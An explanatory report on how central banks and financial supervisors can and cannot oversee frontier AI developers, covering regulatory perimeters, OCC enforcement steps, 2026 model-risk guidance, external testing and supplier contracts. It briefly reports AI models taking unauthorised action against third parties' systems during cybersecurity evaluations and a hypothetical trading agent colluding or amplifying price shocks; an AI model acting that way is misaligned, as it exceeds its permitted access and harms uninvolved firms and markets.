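# Can Financial Regulators Oversee Advanced AI Models? The Powers of Central Banks and Supervisors over Frontier Developers

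## What financial regulators supervise, and why frontier AI became their concern

Financial regulators are public authorities that license and examine banks, insurers, securities firms and payment systems, and punish them when they break the rules. Frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, belong to none of these groups, and bank examiners have no routine right to inspect them.

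For years this mattered little, because regulators mostly saw AI as a tool that a bank might use badly, and they could deal with that by putting pressure on the bank. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, including software that banks run on. Central banks and supervisors soon ranked such models among the main threats to financial stability, the financial system's ability to keep making payments, lending and absorbing losses under strain. Whether the law lets them require anything of the companies that build the models depends on which power they use.

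### Four kinds of authority

A central bank issues money, sets interest rates, lends to banks that run short of cash, and usually runs or oversees the main payment systems. A prudential supervisor checks that each bank or insurer is sound, with enough capital (owners' money that can absorb losses), enough cash, competent managers and reliable computer systems. A market regulator oversees how firms treat investors and customers, looking for fraud, manipulation, bad advice and missing disclosure.

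A macroprudential body monitors the financial system as a whole, because every bank can look healthy by itself while all of them depend on the same supplier or have made the same bet. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, applied this distinction to AI in a Hong Kong speech, *Engaging with the machine* (Breeden, 2024). She separated the dangers that a single firm's managers can control from those that arise when firms' actions affect one another.

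| Job | United States | United Kingdom | Euro area and EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank (ECB) with the national central banks |
| Prudential supervisor | Federal Reserve, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation; the states for insurers | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | ECB with national supervisors for banks; national supervisors for insurers |
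| Market regulator | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | National authorities, with the European Securities and Markets Authority |
| Macroprudential body | Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) | Financial Policy Committee (FPC) | European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), ECB and national authorities |

One institution often does several of these jobs. The PRA and the FPC are both part of the Bank of England. The Banque de France belongs to both the euro area's central banking system and its bank supervision system, as its first deputy governor, Denis Beau (2026), explained in *The challenges posed by AI from the perspective of the central bank*.

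Each body has only the powers that legislation gives it. The Federal Reserve works under the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 and, for companies that own banks, the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956. The SEC works under the securities laws of the 1930s, and FSOC under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Britain's main statute is the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which Parliament reworked after the 2008 crisis. The ECB's monetary powers come from the EU treaties, and its supervisory powers from a 2013 regulation.

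Some bodies can only advise. The ESRB issues warnings and recommendations, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after 2008 to monitor cross-border risks, coordinates national authorities but cannot bind any firm. A central bank governor can therefore express serious concern about a company in public without having any authority over it.

### The regulatory perimeter

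The regulatory perimeter is the line between the firms and activities a regulator has authority over and those it does not. *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026, sets out the British test. A firm falls inside the perimeter if it carries on a specified activity, in relation to a specified product or investment, "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury decides which activities count, and the FCA can only recommend changes.

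Suppose a bank uses Anthropic's Claude to help prepare mortgage recommendations. Advising on mortgages is a specified activity, so the bank is inside the perimeter whatever technology it uses. Anthropic, which sells the bank access to a general-purpose model, is outside it, like the bank's electricity company, because selling software is not a specified activity. American law instead defines much of its perimeter by type of company, such as chartered banks, companies that control banks, and registered broker-dealers, and an ordinary frontier developer is none of these.

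The line is less clear when people consult a chatbot directly. More than a quarter of UK consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for financial advice, according to figures from Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive director who led the review, in The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*. Many of them do not realise that they lack the protections of regulated advice, and a chatbot's personal recommendation can look much like the regulated kind. Mills still judged the activity-based test broadly sound. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), he asked the FCA to start a short review of general-purpose models within three to six months, but did not himself recommend extending the perimeter.

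That review concerns influence over consumers' decisions. If the Treasury extended regulation to chatbots that advise on pensions, the new rules would cover the advice, but not obviously the same model's ability to hack into a bank.

Being outside the perimeter does not put a developer beyond all influence. A supervisor can place duties on a supervised firm (a bank, insurer or market infrastructure such as a clearing house) and let the firm pass them on to its suppliers, which is indirect oversight. Some statutes also let regulators examine or designate particular suppliers. These powers differ a good deal, and it helps to put the same four questions to each:

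1. Who is legally bound: the bank, the developer, or nobody?
2. What can the regulator demand? It might be information, a test, a change to a system, or a halt.
3. What is the sanction for refusing?
4. Does the power reach the model itself, meaning its training, capabilities, safeguards and release, or only a service sold to banks?

The fourth question is the easiest to overlook. A regulator with full authority over a service could require the supplier to keep it online, report incidents, and notify banks before changing versions. A developer could meet all of those duties and still release a far more dangerous model to everyone else.

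### Spring 2026

Regulators were already paying attention to AI before Mythos. In her 2024 speech, Breeden reported that 75% of the UK financial firms in a Bank of England and FCA survey already used it. She mentioned attackers' use of AI but focused mostly on firms' own use. She concluded that the Bank did not yet need new macroprudential policy, but said that requirements applying directly to model providers "might be necessary" one day.

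The Bank's emphasis was similar on 1 April 2026, when it wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee to deny that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It was running scenarios and simulations, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes a focus on herding, the tendency of many trading programs to do the same thing at once.

On 7 April, six days after that letter, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In the Linux kernel, which most of the world's servers run, the model combined several flaws to go from an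 ordinary user's access to complete control.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws first. These were partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed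 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether the model could beat a well-defended system, which a large bank ought to have. That reservation was fair in April but has since become less reassuring. Martin (2026) noted in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that by September, cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had led to advanced models taking unauthorised action against third parties' systems.

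On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) dates the meeting to 7 April. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the chiefs of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. The officials wanted the banks to know about Mythos and the similar models likely to follow, and to protect their systems.

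At the time, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about systemic risk rather than that dispute.

Other authorities followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. On 14 April Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said at Columbia University that the new model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open" and that central banks and regulators had to understand the implications quickly (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). British regulators also called in their banks, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder*. In the same article, Jack Clark of Anthropic described Mythos as "not a special model" and said he expected other companies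 to match it soon.

Meanwhile, Semafor reported in *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model* that the Treasury wanted access to look for vulnerabilities itself. On 21 April a senator questioned Kevin Warsh, the nominee to succeed Powell, about the meeting with the banks. FedScoop (2026) reported his view that the Federal Reserve needed to get ahead of the worst scenarios.

Bessent stayed unusually engaged for a finance minister. When a Fox interviewer asked whether Americans needed to worry about AI hacking into their bank accounts, he answered "You should" (PYMNTS, *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*). Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* on 22 May that he was privately alarmed at how slowly the White House was producing an AI policy, and that he thought one of its senior cyber officials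 was moving too slowly. The White House had again delayed an executive order the day before.

In June, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) traced Bessent's involvement partly to warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment rails, the networks over which banks send one another money. Banks feared an outage that would stop them from making payments. Even a solvent bank can then fail to meet its obligations that day, and the banks waiting for its money may be unable to meet theirs.

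These first responses amount to little when tested against the four questions. The Washington meeting bound nobody, though banks are unlikely to ignore a message from a host to whom their examiners report. In May the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on preparing for AI-related cyber risk, but it worked within existing rules on operational resilience and addressed supervised firms. Anthropic itself decided to keep Mythos Preview off the open market. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, described the company as "agreeing" to hold the model back, which suggests that it was not obeying an order.

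The concern continued after the spring. By the end of August, Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, had written to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern."

### How AI could harm the financial system

Cyberattack is only one way AI could cause financial trouble. Cornelia Holthausen of the ECB was still warning of multiple risks in November, in Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026). Supervisors' legal reach depends most on whether the harm requires a bank to use the model. A supervisor can order a bank to test, limit or switch off a model it uses, but the bank may have nothing to switch off if the harm doesn't depend on its use of the model.

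The risk of herding depends on how firms use AI models. If many trading firms rely on the same few models, they could build up the same positions, partly with borrowed money. A shock might then cause losses and lead lenders to demand their money back, forcing the firms to sell the same assets into a falling market and lose more. The FCA review describes a similar risk in lending, where banks with similar credit models all stop serving the same group of customers at once.

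This risk is still mostly prospective. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, told a central bankers' conference in June that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank of England is running simulations with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features of AI agents produce herding. Supervisors have fairly good control over the part of this risk that comes from banks, but less over the part that comes from hedge funds and other traders they do not examine.

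Misbehaving agents are a separate problem, because a single one can do harm. In 2024 Breeden gave the example of a trading model that is told to make money and learns that it can profit by amplifying a price shock or colluding with another model, though nobody asked it to do either. By 2026 she was raising the possibility of market-wide kill switches. A bank is responsible for its own agents. But an agent run by a developer or testing body can also get into the systems of an uninvolved company, as happened in the incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. That company could be a bank, even one that has never bought an AI product.

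A shared supplier can also fail in two ways. In the first, many banks build on the same model, so an outage, a security breach or a bad update hits them all at once. In the 2024 survey, the top three providers supplied 44% of the third-party models that UK financial firms used, up from 18% in 2022. Banks face this risk only if they use AI, although no single bank can see how many others have chosen the same model. In the second, an attacker uses AI to bring down an ordinary cloud or software company that banks depend on, whether or not they have adopted AI themselves.

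A bank can also lose money on debt that pays for AI data centres, even if it runs no AI models itself.

The remaining route is cyberattack, which alarmed officials in April and is the hardest to address through banks. It involves a developer that trains a model, an attacker who obtains it, a software company whose product has a flaw, and a bank that runs the product. Only the bank reliably falls under financial supervision. Its supervisor can make it patch faster, rehearse its recovery and hold capital against operational losses, but cannot use its authority over the bank to change what the model can do or who may have it.

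Harm can arise even without an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by early June. Every fix changes a working system, and a faulty update can do damage by itself, as the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike's did in 2024. Delaying a fix is also dangerous, because attackers can study a published patch to work out the flaw it repairs. Writing to the Treasury Committee on 9 July, Bailey (2026) warned that the volume of patching could become a source of systemic risk without any malicious use.

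Anthropic hopes to give defenders a lasting advantage. The ESRB also expects the models to strengthen defences eventually, but thinks attackers have the edge in the short to medium term, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026). In his July letter, Bailey noted that people seemed to have used the models mainly for defence so far, while access to the most powerful versions remained restricted. He did not expect that to last. Breeden had estimated that openly downloadable models lag the best closed ones by perhaps four to eight months.

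In Bailey's view, the balance depended on how quickly firms strengthen their processes for finding and fixing flaws, which capabilities improve next, and how soon malicious actors get access to frontier models. A bank supervisor can give orders about the first, but the other two depend largely on the developers.

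## Rules on how banks themselves use AI models

Supervisors have the strongest authority over AI when a bank uses it. They can ask what a model does, tell the bank to fix weak controls around it and, if the bank refuses, go to court. But much of what they publish about AI has no legal force of its own. In April 2026, the US agencies also excluded generative AI, the kind that frontier developers sell, from their main guidance on models.

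### From guidance to penalty

A rule has the force of law. US agencies make rules under powers granted by Congress, usually after publishing a draft for comment. Guidance only sets out what an agency regards as good practice. Five US agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), confirmed in 2018 that they do not take enforcement action based on guidance, according to the CFPB's *Agencies Issue Statement Reaffirming the Role of Supervisory Guidance*. The FDIC later wrote that statement into its regulations, in *Role of Supervisory Guidance*.

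Banks still pay attention to guidance because their examiners know the guidance too. For example, Shannon Kelly, a consultant and former senior regulator, writes in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* that under the previous US guidance on models, banks ran box-ticking checks that did more to protect them from supervisors' scrutiny than to manage risk.

A supervisor has to take a series of steps to make an expectation binding on a particular bank. The OCC set out these steps for the banks it supervises in two manuals that it revised in August 2026, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* and *Matters Requiring Attention*. Suppose one of those banks lets an AI agent release customers' payments without a person's approval. The agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, runs on a frontier developer's model.

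1. An examiner asks which payments the agent can release, how the bank tested it and who can stop it. The OCC can usually get the bank's documents under its ordinary power to examine.
2. If she finds a weakness that does not yet threaten foreseeable material harm, she can write a "supervisory observation". The bank need not act on it. She may not track its response, and she may not escalate the matter just because the bank ignored her.
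3. For something more serious she can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written finding addressed to the bank's board and management. It sets out the concern, its cause, its possible consequences, the correction she expects and management's commitment to a timetable. She must show that the practice departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. She must also show that it has materially harmed the bank's finances, or could reasonably be expected to, or that it puts the federal deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. A substantive violation of banking law also qualifies.
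4. If the bank does not correct the problem in time, the OCC can seek a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that it typically keeps out of public view.
5. The main formal step is a cease-and-desist order, which the OCC publishes and a federal court can enforce. The OCC needs a legal ground, such as a substantive violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice".
6. A bank that breaks the order risks fines, and a wilful breach is grounds for receivership, in which the authorities take over the bank.

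The OCC can skip steps when it has legal grounds. In this example, it could order the bank to go back to having a person approve payments, or to stop using the agent. The order would bind only the bank, so the developer could still sell the same model to anyone else.

Much depends on what counts as unsafe or unsound, and the test has recently become narrower. Courts had often relied on a description that John Horne, a savings-bank regulator, gave Congress in 1966, which covered imprudent conduct that could lead to "abnormal risk or loss or damage". The OCC and FDIC defined the term in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2026), which took effect on 2 November. A practice now qualifies only if it has already done material harm, or is *likely* to do material financial harm to the bank or put the insurance fund at material risk. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted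 comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The OCC had also begun reviewing its outstanding MRAs against a similar test in February, as Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reported.

Supporters of the change told the agencies that too many findings concerned non-financial matters and that bank staff spent more and more time on examiners' demands. The agencies cited the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and other banks as a reason to concentrate on material financial risk. Opponents said that the new test would stop examiners from acting early, and that weak operational controls can do harm before any loss appears in the accounts.

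The opponents' worry seems well founded for AI. The OCC forbids MRAs that rest on "speculative concerns about future harm", and an examiner worried about what an AI agent might do after its next update has few past losses to cite. Examiners have more scope to act on cybersecurity, because the OCC accepts that security failings can meet the MRA standard if they are severe enough that attackers could be expected to cause material financial harm, for instance by shutting down services or stealing data.

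Some commenters also complained that the rule ignores risks to the financial system as a whole. The agencies answered that such risks are not the focus of these powers. An examiner would therefore struggle to fault a bank merely for relying on the same model as every other bank, although central bankers describe this as a danger.

The OCC can also enforce certain safety and soundness standards that Congress authorised the agencies to set as guidelines. The OCC's *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance* does not change their legal status. When a bank does not meet these standards, the OCC can send a notice of deficiency that requires a plan. If the bank does not submit the plan or follow it, the OCC can impose an order. The OCC suggests this process for serious or repeated failings in information technology that must be fixed but are unlikely to cause material financial harm.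 It may be the more practical choice for a badly controlled AI system that has not yet lost the bank any money.

In a formal investigation, the OCC can also subpoena documents from third parties, meaning people and companies not directly affiliated with the bank. Nothing in the manual exempts frontier developers, so the OCC could presumably demand, for example, a developer's records of how the agent behaved at that bank. Those records would give the OCC evidence about the bank's conduct, but the subpoena power would not let it order the developer to change the model.

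The OCC aims to present a proposed enforcement action within 180 days of the start of the examination work that prompted it. Breeden estimates that openly downloadable models take about as long to catch up with the best closed ones. By the time a bank sees a draft order about its use of a frontier model, anyone may be able to download a model with similar capabilities.

### The 2026 guidance on model risk

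Long before chatbots, banks relied on statistical models to score borrowers, price loans and spot money laundering. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on managing such models, usually called SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

The three agencies replaced that text on 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2 and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. In the bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems and its examiners' handbook on model risk management. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more principles-based.

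The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is also non-binding, and states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

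The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies theory from statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it.

A mortgage model shows what the definition is for. It takes a borrower's income, debts and payment history and estimates, say, a 3% chance of default. The guidance describes three ways to check it:

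- The bank examines its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data suit the purpose.
- It compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, roughly 300 should have defaulted.
- It keeps monitoring the model as customers, products and markets change.

People with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to force a change should do the criticising, which the agencies call "effective challenge".

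The guidance does not cover generative AI such as Claude or ChatGPT, which produces text, code or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks. The agencies exclude both in a footnote, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as a bank's in-house fraud-scoring model.

It is unclear whether the guidance applies when a bank asks a language model to read a loan file and state a probability of default, which is a quantitative estimate by any ordinary meaning. Kelly reads the exclusion as applying to generative and agentic systems "that do not produce quantitative estimates", which would bring this use under the guidance. Her reading fits the definition, but the footnote contains no such qualification, and its plain words exclude the language model however the bank uses it.

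The agencies had some reason to treat these systems separately. A bank can check a default estimate against whether the borrower defaults, but no comparable event shows whether a summary of a loan file is right. Detailed expectations might also have been out of date within months. But the guidance therefore offers the least help with the systems that banks find hardest to judge. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized it for leaving bankers to sort out many of their concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves.

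The agencies say that a bank's broader risk management should determine the controls on whatever the guidance omits, and Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that generative and agentic systems remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. An examiner can still ask about the payment agent, but has fewer written standards to hold the bank to.

In April the agencies said they would issue a request for information covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". A month later Orrick (2026), another law firm, still described the request as planned. It would gather evidence and opinions without binding anyone, though the answers could shape later expectations.

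### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed these systems more fully on 4 November 2026, when federal agencies could no longer call them "Artificial Intelligence". President Trump had signed Executive Order 14434, which replaced that term, on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in all official communications, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

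The OCC uses the new name for the technologies that federal law already called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The name does not refer to AI that outperforms humans, and the OCC even applies it to a simple agent that follows fixed rules.

Bulletin 2026-54 is a guide for examiners. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it. It mainly covers generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already deals with the rest. The OCC groups its sixteen components under six "pillars", and two of the components each appear under two pillars.

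| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank permits the system to do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human approval or monitoring; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
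| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human approval or monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testing; documentation and auditability; supplier risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

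For the bank with the payment agent, an examiner might begin with what the agent is allowed to do and which systems it can access. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains the two kinds of human control she would look for. A human "in the loop" approves each payment before the agent releases it, while a human "on the loop" watches the agent and has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. On-the-loop control is weaker if the agent releases thousands of payments before anyone notices an error.

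The OCC suggests sorting uses by how much harm they could do, how much power to act the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

This approach makes sense for protecting a bank, since a simple program with access to the payment system can do more damage than an advanced one that writes memos. But it also means that the most capable model may get very light scrutiny. Officials worried in April about Mythos because of what it could do in anyone's hands. If a bank used the same model to tidy up meeting notes, the OCC's approach would probably rank that use near the bottom.

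The OCC wants banks to manage AI's effects within their existing risk categories, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category. If a chatbot misstates the terms of a loan, the bank has a compliance problem, just as it would if a clerk had misstated them. Banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept.

The drawback is that a bank could use one developer's model in customer service, fraud checks and software maintenance, record each use under a different risk category, and never work out what would happen if all three failed together. The OCC recognises that AI can affect several categories at once but takes care not to imply "any requirement to aggregate" the risk. Morrison Foerster point out that a bank may still choose to report concentrations to its board.

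According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's plans for containing failures under the framework may also cover outside agents that use its channels, such as a customer's AI assistant logging in to move money. The bank doesn't choose that agent or the model behind it, but it can limit what the agent does after it logs in.

The framework does not bind banks. The OCC says it is not setting expectations for them, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that banks need not use the document to assess themselves. Many surely will anyway, because it is the closest thing they have to a list of the examiner's questions.

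### What supervisors were asking by October

Examiners began questioning banks without waiting for the framework. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported for Reuters that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about advanced models. Unnamed sources said examiners wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

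Those questions go further than the published texts. The April guidance, for example, does not specifically address where a model comes from. A question is only the first step, and a bank only has to answer it. But a bank that gets the same question from several examiners may well decide that a Chinese model is not worth the trouble. Supervisors would then have affected a developer's sales without issuing a finding. Anand and colleagues do not report that this has happened.

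The same sources said the Bank of England and the ECB were focused instead on pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, out of concern that AI could seriously disrupt markets sooner than they had feared. A senior executive at a large European bank was worried about major damage within six months.

Recovery plans are useful even if a bank has no AI of its own. The British authorities' joint statement of May 2026 took the same approach by relying on operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep important services running through a disruption. A bank has to recover its payment system whether an AI-assisted attacker, a faulty patch or a flood brought it down. Resilience is therefore a better tool than model risk guidance against the threat that alarmed officials in April, and in Britain it is based on rules that already bind supervised firms. However, it does not make an attack less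 likely, and it places no requirements on the developer.

The FSB is working on international expectations for firms' own use of AI. In June 2026 it published for comment a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*. Kelly lists its twelve practices, which cover:

- strategy and board oversight, accountability, the place of AI in the firm's risk framework and the organisation's ability to adapt
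- assessing how much each use matters, and choosing a suitable system for it
- data governance, explainability, performance and human oversight
- cyber risk and the risks that come with outside AI suppliers

The FSB's practices overlap heavily with the OCC's sixteen components. They differ mainly in audience, since the OCC wrote for its own examiners and the FSB for financial firms worldwide. The FSB's practices will have legal effect only where national authorities write them into rules or enforce them through existing duties.

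### Testing a model from the outside

All these texts assume that a bank can find out whether its AI works. If the bank built the model itself, it can inspect the code, the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A bank that rents a frontier model usually can't see any of these, only the text it sends in and the text it gets back.

The agencies faced a milder version of this problem in April, when they acknowledged in the Federal Reserve's text that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods. They still described it as sound practice to understand a supplier's model, including its design and the data behind it. That is demanding even for a credit score. It is close to impossible for a frontier model, which the guidance excludes anyway, because a bank cannot review training data that the developer will not show it. Kelly, who has worked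 on both sides, calls effective validation of suppliers' AI "very difficult" for this reason.

The developer can also change the model. If the bank spends two months testing its payment agent and the developer then releases a new version, the test results apply to a system the bank no longer runs. The OCC's framework partly allows for this. Morrison Foerster report that a bank may adapt how often and how independently it validates a system to the pace of change and to its reliance on "continuously updated models". The bank's contract determines whether it gets any warning of a change.

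Banks can reasonably reply that they do not need to understand a model completely to use it safely, any more than they need to understand an employee's brain. They can test its outputs on their own tasks and restrict what it may do. A bank could run the payment agent on last year's payments, for example, and compare its decisions with the correct ones. The bank could let the agent prepare payments but not release them, cap the amounts, log every action and keep a manual process ready. Staff would repeat the tests before any new version goes live.

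This works well for ordinary mistakes in limited jobs, and it fits the OCC's emphasis on consequences. An agent that can only prepare payments does little harm when it gets one wrong, provided the person who approves them carefully checks each one.

Testing works less well for rare failures. If the agent handles 1,000 test payments without an error, and the tests are independent and resemble real payments, the bank can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.3%. (If the rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 successes is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003.) A bank that processes 100,000 payments a month could still see up to about 300 errors a month. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the bank would need around 300,000 error-free tests, and it might have to start again with a new version of the model.

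Even that calculation assumes that failures occur at random. An attacker looks for an instruction that makes the agent misbehave, and a large sample of normal payments may never include one. Banks can hire people to attack their own systems, a practice called red teaming, which Kelly recommends for generative AI. Red teaming will find some weaknesses, but finding none proves little. Restricting the agent's powers is therefore the stronger part of the banks' reply, because a payment cap works whatever the cause of the failure, provided the agent can't change it.

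The restrictions cover only the bank's own use of a model. A bank that tests an agent on payments learns almost nothing about whether the same model can break into a hospital or another bank. If it did find such a dangerous ability, it could stop using the model and tell its supervisor and the developer, but it could not make the developer withdraw the model.

Kelly would like an independent non-profit body to certify AI models for the whole industry. Under strict confidentiality agreements, developers could show it the algorithms and data they keep from customers, and it could run deeper tests than individual banks can. This would spare hundreds of banks from each testing the same model badly. But the developer would have to agree to give the certifier access to its model, the certification would have to be repeated for each major version, and every bank would still need to test its own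 use. The FDIC asked for views on voluntary certification of models and technology suppliers in July 2020.

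## What banks must demand of AI suppliers by contract

A bank that rents a frontier model can see little of how it works and may get no warning when it changes, unless the supplier has agreed otherwise by contract. Under third-party risk rules, supervisors therefore expect banks to negotiate for certain rights. This can give supervisors indirect influence over a frontier developer they have no authority over, but only if the developer, or a company that resells its model, agrees to the terms.

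### How a bank's duty becomes a contract term

US banks must operate safely and obey the law, and they keep that responsibility when they hire another company to do the work. If a supplier's AI agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the bank answers to its supervisor as if its own clerk had made the mistake. The bank needs some control over the supplier to meet that responsibility. It has no legal authority over another company, so it must get that control by contract.

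The main American text on this is the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the FDIC and the OCC in June 2023. The agencies proposed a replacement in September 2026 but have not finished it. They follow a relationship with a supplier through five stages:

1. **Planning.** The bank works out why it wants the service, what could go wrong, and how it would move the work elsewhere or do it itself.
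2. **Due diligence.** It investigates the supplier's finances, experience, security, subcontractors and ability to keep running through a disruption. If the supplier won't share something, the bank records the gap and looks for another safeguard or another supplier.
3. **Contract.** It negotiates the rights it will need later.
4. **Monitoring.** It reads performance and audit reports, meets the supplier and tests its own controls. Sometimes it tests the supplier's controls too.
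5. **Termination.** It moves the work, recovers its data and closes the supplier's access to its systems.

The agencies expect banks to take more care with "critical activities", such as those that could seriously affect customers or the bank's finances. Each bank decides which of its activities are critical. The payment agent from the previous section would surely qualify at most banks, but a tool that tidies up meeting notes would not.

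Like the guidance on model risk, this text is not binding. In the version printed in the Federal Register (2023), the agencies told commenters that it imposes no new requirements. A signed contract binds the supplier, but only to the bank. If the supplier breaks a promise, the bank can claim damages or end the contract. The supervisor is not a party to the contract and can only put pressure on the bank. Even that is harder now, because the OCC and FDIC apply a stricter test to formal findings, and a missing audit clause alone would probably not meet it.

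### The clauses that matter for an AI model

The agencies list 17 topics for a bank to consider in a contract, from insurance to customer complaints. Six matter most for a frontier model. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the payment agent.

| Clause | What the agencies suggest | What the bank would want for its payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and access | Regular independent audits of the supplier and its relevant subcontractors, possibly a right for the bank to run its own, and a duty to fix problems | Security audits, test results and records of what the agent did |
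| Notice of changes | Warning of significant strategic or operational changes that could affect the service | Warning before a new version replaces the one it tested |
| Incident reporting | Timely disclosure of security breaches, with their likely effects and the planned correction | A report if someone steals the bank's data or finds an instruction that makes the agent misbehave |
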